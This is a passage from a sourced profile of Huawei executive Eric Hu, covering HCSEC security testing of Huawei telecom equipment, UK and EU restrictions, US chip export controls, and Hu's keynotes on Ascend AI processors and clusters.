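Progress in the first year was mixed, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), which covers 2019. HCSEC had now confirmed binary equivalence for eight product builds, and Huawei had simplified the build process for some British products. But HCSEC also found critical vulnerabilities in equipment for fixed-line networks, and operators had to take extraordinary measures to contain the risk. Huawei's repair introduced another major fault, and the NCSC then required Huawei to rewrite the affected code completely.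 Most damaging for Hu's promise, one product with significant vulnerabilities had already been through the improvement programme.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* credits Huawei with sustained progress on individual problems during 2020, including the replacement of circuit boards that ran the outdated software. However, the Oversight Board saw "no overall improvement" towards the quality the NCSC expected. The report appeared in June 2021, the month of the Dongguan opening, when the programme had about two years left.

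### Chinese law and future updates

Better engineering would not have removed the House committee's objection about Chinese law. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work. At the December meeting, a reporter set aside whether Beijing had ever asked Huawei to spy and asked on what legal grounds the company could refuse such a request.

Hu replied by citing a foreign ministry spokesperson, who had said on December 10 that no Chinese law requires companies to install back doors. He compared China's counter-terrorism and security laws to those of the United States and Australia, and said that Chinese agencies had to act within the law. He said Huawei had never received a request for "improper information" and would handle any future request strictly according to the law.

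He did not name any grounds for refusal. A promise to obey the law does little to reassure people who are worried about what the law requires. The ministry's statement also did not fully answer the question, because a company can help an intelligence service without building in a back door, for example by sharing information about a network or a flaw it has found.

Software updates make this a practical problem for inspectors, because each update can change code that testers have already approved. Operators have to keep installing updates, partly to repair the kind of vulnerabilities HCSEC found. The NCSC aimed to have every relevant product evaluated at least once every two years, but Huawei's patches could alter a large part of a product between evaluations. In 2019 four British operators were using five different versions of Huawei's 5G base station software, and HCSEC had to analyse each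 one.

Huawei promised binary equivalence for all officially released versions of the carrier products it sold in Britain from December 2020. If it kept this promise, inspectors could tell when the program an operator installed did not match the code they had received. They would still have to read the new code and recognise anything malicious in it, possibly while the operator was waiting for an urgent repair.

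Hu also told the reporters that hardly any company in the industry could claim to use no Chinese-made parts. Ding had made a similar argument in 2012, and the committee's reply about ownership also applies to Hu's. A government could accept every test result and still decide not to depend on Huawei for future updates.

### Restrictions in Britain and the European Union

The NCSC continued to regard inspection as the best way to manage Huawei's presence in Britain, even as the findings got worse. After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, however, the company began replacing American components. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, the redesigned hardware would take more effort to examine and might limit how many products HCSEC could cover.

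In July 2020, after the United States tightened its sanctions, the British government decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks. The oversight board had no part in that decision. Operators could not buy Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of 2020, and a legally binding direction in October 2022 gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they had already installed. The ban applies to future products however well they perform in tests, contrary to the principle Hu had argued for.

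Under the 5G security measures the European Union agreed in January 2020, member states were to assess suppliers and restrict those they considered high-risk, taking into account possible interference by a foreign state. Some, but not all, excluded Huawei. In June 2023 the European Commission said that restrictions on Huawei and ZTE were justified, and in January 2026 it proposed legislation requiring the removal of high-risk suppliers from mobile networks.

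## Presenting Huawei's AI and computing strategy

Hu presented Huawei's computing strategy at the company's HUAWEI CONNECT conference in September 2019, and its plans for AI models at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2023. Both strategies depended on Ascend, Huawei's line of AI processors, which Eric Xu had introduced in 2018. Between the two speeches, American export controls cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese company that made its chips.

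### Ascend and the export controls

Xu announced Ascend and the company's first AI strategy on October 10, 2018, according to Huawei (2018). The first two processors were the Ascend 310 and the Ascend 910. Forrester's *Key Takeaways From Huawei Connect 2018* described the 910 as a 7-nanometre chip. The figure refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers generally mean denser, more efficient circuits. Huawei designed the chips but had no factory that could make them, so it relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

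In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which meant that exporting American technology to it required a licence. Huawei lost normal access to American components and chip-design software. But the restrictions generally did not cover foreign-made goods if American content made up no more than a quarter of their value, so TSMC could keep making Huawei's chips.

The Commerce Department closed that gap in 2020. A rule it issued in May required foreign factories to get a licence before making chips to Huawei's designs with American equipment or software, which all the advanced factories used. In August the department extended the rule to chips designed by other companies, so that Huawei could not buy substitutes. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in mid-September. Huawei could still design processors, but for advanced manufacturing it now depended mainly on SMIC, a Chinese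 chipmaker that could not buy the most advanced production machines.

The damage extended beyond AI. Huawei could not ship many of its high-end phones because it lacked chips, and its revenue fell sharply in 2021, according to TechInsights' *Huawei*.

### The 2019 keynote

Hu gave his Huawei Connect keynote on September 18, 2019, near the end of his first turn as rotating chairman. Huawei was already on the Entity List, but TSMC was still making Huawei's chips. According to the machine-made transcript of *Live From Huawei Connect 2019 Day 1 Keynote* (2019), which contains obvious errors, Hu told the audience that friends had been asking whether he was all right, and that the company was doing fine.

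Hu began by describing how the problems people give to computers had changed. When he learned programming at university, a computer followed explicit rules, taking in an equation and returning the result. Nobody can write reliable rules for recognising a cat in a photograph, so researchers have the machine find statistical patterns in examples, more than a million in Hu's illustration. He called this "brute-force computing" and estimated that within five years it would use 80 percent of all computing power. Huawei's press release (2019) put the share of AI computing at more than 80 percent. According to Enterprise IT News, Hu also cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the computing market would be worth over $2 trillion by 2023.

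Huawei's strategy for this market had four parts. The first was chip architecture, the basic design of a processor. Hu argued that the industry needed new architectures because, after decades, the steady gains from shrinking circuits were nearly exhausted. Huawei's answer was Da Vinci, the architecture behind Ascend. It had launched Da Vinci the year before and meant to use it in everything from earphones to data centres.

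Huawei would also keep investing in a full range of processors. Besides Ascend, it had Kunpeng for ordinary servers, Kirin for phones and other smart devices, and Honghu for smart screens.

The third part set limits on Huawei's business. The company would not sell processors separately, but customers could rent computing power through its cloud service, and partners could buy circuit boards and modules to build into their own machines. Huawei would release its server operating system, database and AI development software as open source and leave applications to others. These limits gave hardware and software companies some assurance that Huawei would not take over their business once they had committed to its technology.

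Lastly, Huawei promised to spend another $1.5 billion on its developer programme over five years, to raise the number of developers from 1.3 million to 5 million. Most AI programmers wrote their software for processors from the American company Nvidia, and moving it to Ascend took work. Few people would have used Ascend chips, even fast ones, without enough developers willing to do this.

Hu said he was speaking on the company's behalf, and he credited Xu with announcing the AI portfolio a year earlier. He admitted that Huawei had launched only part of it at the time and that some partners had wondered when the rest would come. The portfolio was now complete. Under Huawei's rules the board decides on strategy, and Hu was leading the board that September, so he very likely helped approve what he announced. The speech does not show that he devised any of it. Whoever held the chair also tended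 to give the conference keynote. Xu gave it in September 2024 and September 2025, both times during his own turn as chair.

### The Atlas 900 and its record

The main new product in the keynote was the Atlas 900, an AI cluster in which many processors work together on one training job. Hu called it the fastest in the world. It had trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, in 59.8 seconds, ten seconds faster than the previous record.

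ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. The usual test measures how long a system takes to train it to a set accuracy on about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Each processor holds a complete copy of the model and works through its own share of the photographs. The processors then combine their corrections to the parameters and continue with the next batch. Training quickly therefore requires both fast chips and a fast network between them.

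Huawei ran the test itself, and its press release does not state the accuracy reached. It gives the cluster's size only as "thousands" of processors, while Sixth Tone (2019) put it at 1,024. The number matters because a cluster can set a record with better chips or with more of them.

ResNet-50 was a standard benchmark in 2019, but a good result on it is weak evidence of how well a system can train today's language models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. That is more than 60,000 times as many as ResNet-50. No single processor can hold such a model, so engineers have to divide the model itself among many processors, which exchange intermediate results throughout the calculation. This puts far more strain on the network and on each chip's memory than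 training ResNet-50 does.

Training a large language model also takes weeks or months, long enough for parts to fail repeatedly, and a one-minute run shows almost nothing about how a cluster handles those failures. In April 2026 DIGITIMES wrote that the main difficulty with a 10,000-processor cluster is keeping it supplied with data, cooled, connected and coordinated during long training runs.

### Industry models and larger clusters, 2023

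By the time Hu spoke at the opening of WAIC on July 6, 2023, ChatGPT had made language models the main subject of the conference. Hu had the title of rotating chairman, but it was Meng's turn to lead the company.

Hu said that AI had to become useful to industry and scientific research, Wang Ke reported in the China Securities Journal (*龙头企业集体亮相 AI创新成果百花齐放*, 2023). Huawei would work towards this by building a strong base of computing power and moving from general models to industry models, which are adapted to the data and tasks of one field. *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (Shanghai Information Office, 2023) lists finance, manufacturing, medicine and railways among the industries where Hu said Huawei's AI was in use.

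Hu used an old Chinese saying, "read ten thousand books and travel ten thousand miles," to explain how AI models develop. A model "reads" when it learns from a huge amount of general data and "travels" when developers adapt it to work in a particular industry, according to the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily (2023). The newspaper's example from Huawei was a model that could forecast the next week's weather around the world in seconds. That is an impressive use of AI, but the model had learned from decades of weather records, so it is weak evidence that a general language model can become a specialist.

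Most of the speakers that day agreed with Hu. A Tencent executive said that general models could handle about 80 percent of an industry's problems but tended to make mistakes on the rest, so companies needed smaller models of their own. Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all hoped to sell such models or the computing power behind them, so their agreement does not independently confirm that industry models were the better approach.

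Hu also said that Huawei's largest Ascend cluster had grown from 4,000 cards to 16,000 (a card is a circuit board that carries an AI processor) and that its efficiency had risen by 10 percent, according to the enthusiast site Huawei Central. Analysts at Caitong Securities gave the same two sizes in August without naming a speaker. The sizes are therefore probably Huawei's official ones, but only Huawei Central attributed them to Hu, and neither the China Securities Journal nor the Shanghai Information Office mentioned them.

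Other executives soon took over presenting the strategy. That September, Meng announced a company-wide strategy called All Intelligence, according to Thailand4's *Huawei Connect 2023*. At the same conference, David Wang launched the Atlas 900 SuperCluster, which could link up to 18,000 processors. Huawei's *Accelerate Intelligence with Custom-built AI Models for All Industries* (2023) gives his keynote.

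Hu returned to computing power in *Stay Grounded for Steady and Long-term Growth*, his New Year message for 2024, this time writing as acting head of the board (Hu, 2023). He wrote that large general models were turning AI from workshop production into an industry and would need "an incredible amount of computing power", so Huawei had to build "a leading computing backbone" to supply it. He wanted established businesses to transfer some of their best managers and experts to newer ones such as computing and cloud services. He also told all business units to avoid "blind optimism" and watch their inventories.

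Reuters had seen a copy of the internal message, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei’s comeback* (2023). The message is better evidence of Hu as a manager than the conference speeches, because it told staff where to put people and money. But it presents those priorities as the company's and does not indicate which ones came from him.

### How the forecasts turned out

Hu's two numerical forecasts from 2019 are hard to score. Huawei's press release does not define the $2 trillion computing market, and the total depends heavily on what counts as computing. Nobody measures the world's total use of computing power either, so the 80 percent estimate cannot be checked against an agreed figure. The general direction was right. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reported that almost every major Chinese computing company at WAIC in July 2026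 showed a "supernode", a group of AI processors linked so closely that they work like one computer.

Huawei's target of five million developers is easier to check, but only in part. The target covered the company's whole developer programme, including people who worked only with Kunpeng, while Caitong Securities' count of more than 1.8 million by July 2023 covered only Ascend developers. The lower figure therefore does not show that Huawei was behind.

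Huawei fell furthest short of its hopes for Da Vinci, which it had designed to provide "a steady and abundant supply of affordable computing power". Hu had discussed the limits of chip technology in 2019, but the limits on manufacturing turned out to be tighter. In September 2024 Xu told a Huawei audience that American sanctions and the weaknesses of China's own chipmaking were restricting the supply of computing power, according to Geopolitechs' *Solving China's Computing Power Shortage through “Architectural Innovation”*.

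SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, published in 2025, shows how dependent Ascend still was on Taiwan. The research firm estimated that 2.9 million TSMC-made dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a processor, were available for Ascend. These were enough for 800,000 Ascend 910B processors and about 1.05 million of the newer 910C. TSMC had not supplied Huawei directly since 2020, and the dies reportedly came through orders from another Chinese company, Sophgo. SMIC was expanding quickly, but it still had trouble with output and with the share of its chips that worked.

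Huawei responded by linking more processors together. Hu had pointed to a related approach in 2022, citing a Huawei patent application for stacking chips in three dimensions as a way to build leading systems without the most advanced manufacturing, according to the profile published with the transcript of *Live From Huawei Connect 2019 Day 1 Keynote*. By then he was also arguing that splitting up the world's chip supply chains was bad for the industry.

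Xu took the approach much further in his September 2025 keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025). He announced two supernodes, which Huawei calls SuperPoDs, with 8,192 and 15,488 Ascend processors, and plans to combine many of them into clusters, as Verdict reported. The table compares the clusters that Huawei executives presented.

| Date | Presented by | Cluster | Ascend processors |
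|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Hu | Atlas 900 | 1,024 (Sixth Tone) or "thousands" (Huawei) |
| July 2023 | Hu, according to Huawei Central | Ascend AI cluster | 16,000 |
| September 2023 | Wang | Atlas 900 SuperCluster | up to 18,000 |
| September 2025 | Xu | Atlas 950 SuperCluster | more than 500,000 |
| September 2025 | Xu | Atlas 960 SuperCluster | more than 1 million |

Huawei announced these sizes but had not necessarily built systems that large. The Shenzhen cluster that DIGITIMES described in April 2026 had about 10,000 Ascend 910C cards. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD debuted at WAIC that July, and Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC* described a version with 1,024 cards, an eighth of the size Xu had announced. Huawei may have been showing a smaller configuration of the same design. At the same event, its Chinese rival Sugon exhibited what China Daily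 called the country's first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 cards.

A cluster of weaker chips needs more of them to do the same work, so it needs more connections and usually more electricity. Huawei still lacks access to TSMC's best manufacturing and the leading suppliers' fastest memory, so its plans for the next generations of Ascend chips rely on a new architecture and its own types of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*.

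Ascend has nonetheless become a serious alternative to Nvidia in China. A group including Huawei used at least 1,000 Ascend 910C processors for the post-training of V4-Pro, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training. Training had been the hardest part of AI work for Chinese companies to move off Nvidia's hardware. However, post-training usually takes much less computing than initial training, so this does not prove that Ascend can handle all of the training for a model of that size.

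### Hu on the risks of AI

Hu has said very little on record about the risks of AI. His one remark about privacy in the 2019 keynote was that if phones and other devices did some of the computing, people would not have to upload all their personal data to the cloud. That is a real advantage, but he presented it as a benefit of Huawei's design and did not discuss what companies should be allowed to do with the data they collect.

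In his New Year message, Hu called cyber security and privacy "the cornerstones of our ongoing business development" and urged closer attention to legal compliance. He was chairing the GSPC at the time, so these subjects were part of his job. He was writing about Huawei's business as a whole and did not mention safety, ethics or regulation in connection with AI.

Hu had an obvious occasion to discuss how to control AI at WAIC in 2023, where several speakers addressed the subject. Wenhui Daily reported that the AI researcher Yann LeCun wanted developers to build goals and safety limits into AI systems, and that Microsoft's Hou Yang set out six principles for responsible AI. The newspaper quoted Hu only on industry models. He may have discussed controlling AI in parts of his speech that reporters left out, and there is no good basis for saying whether he favours or opposes stricter AI rules.
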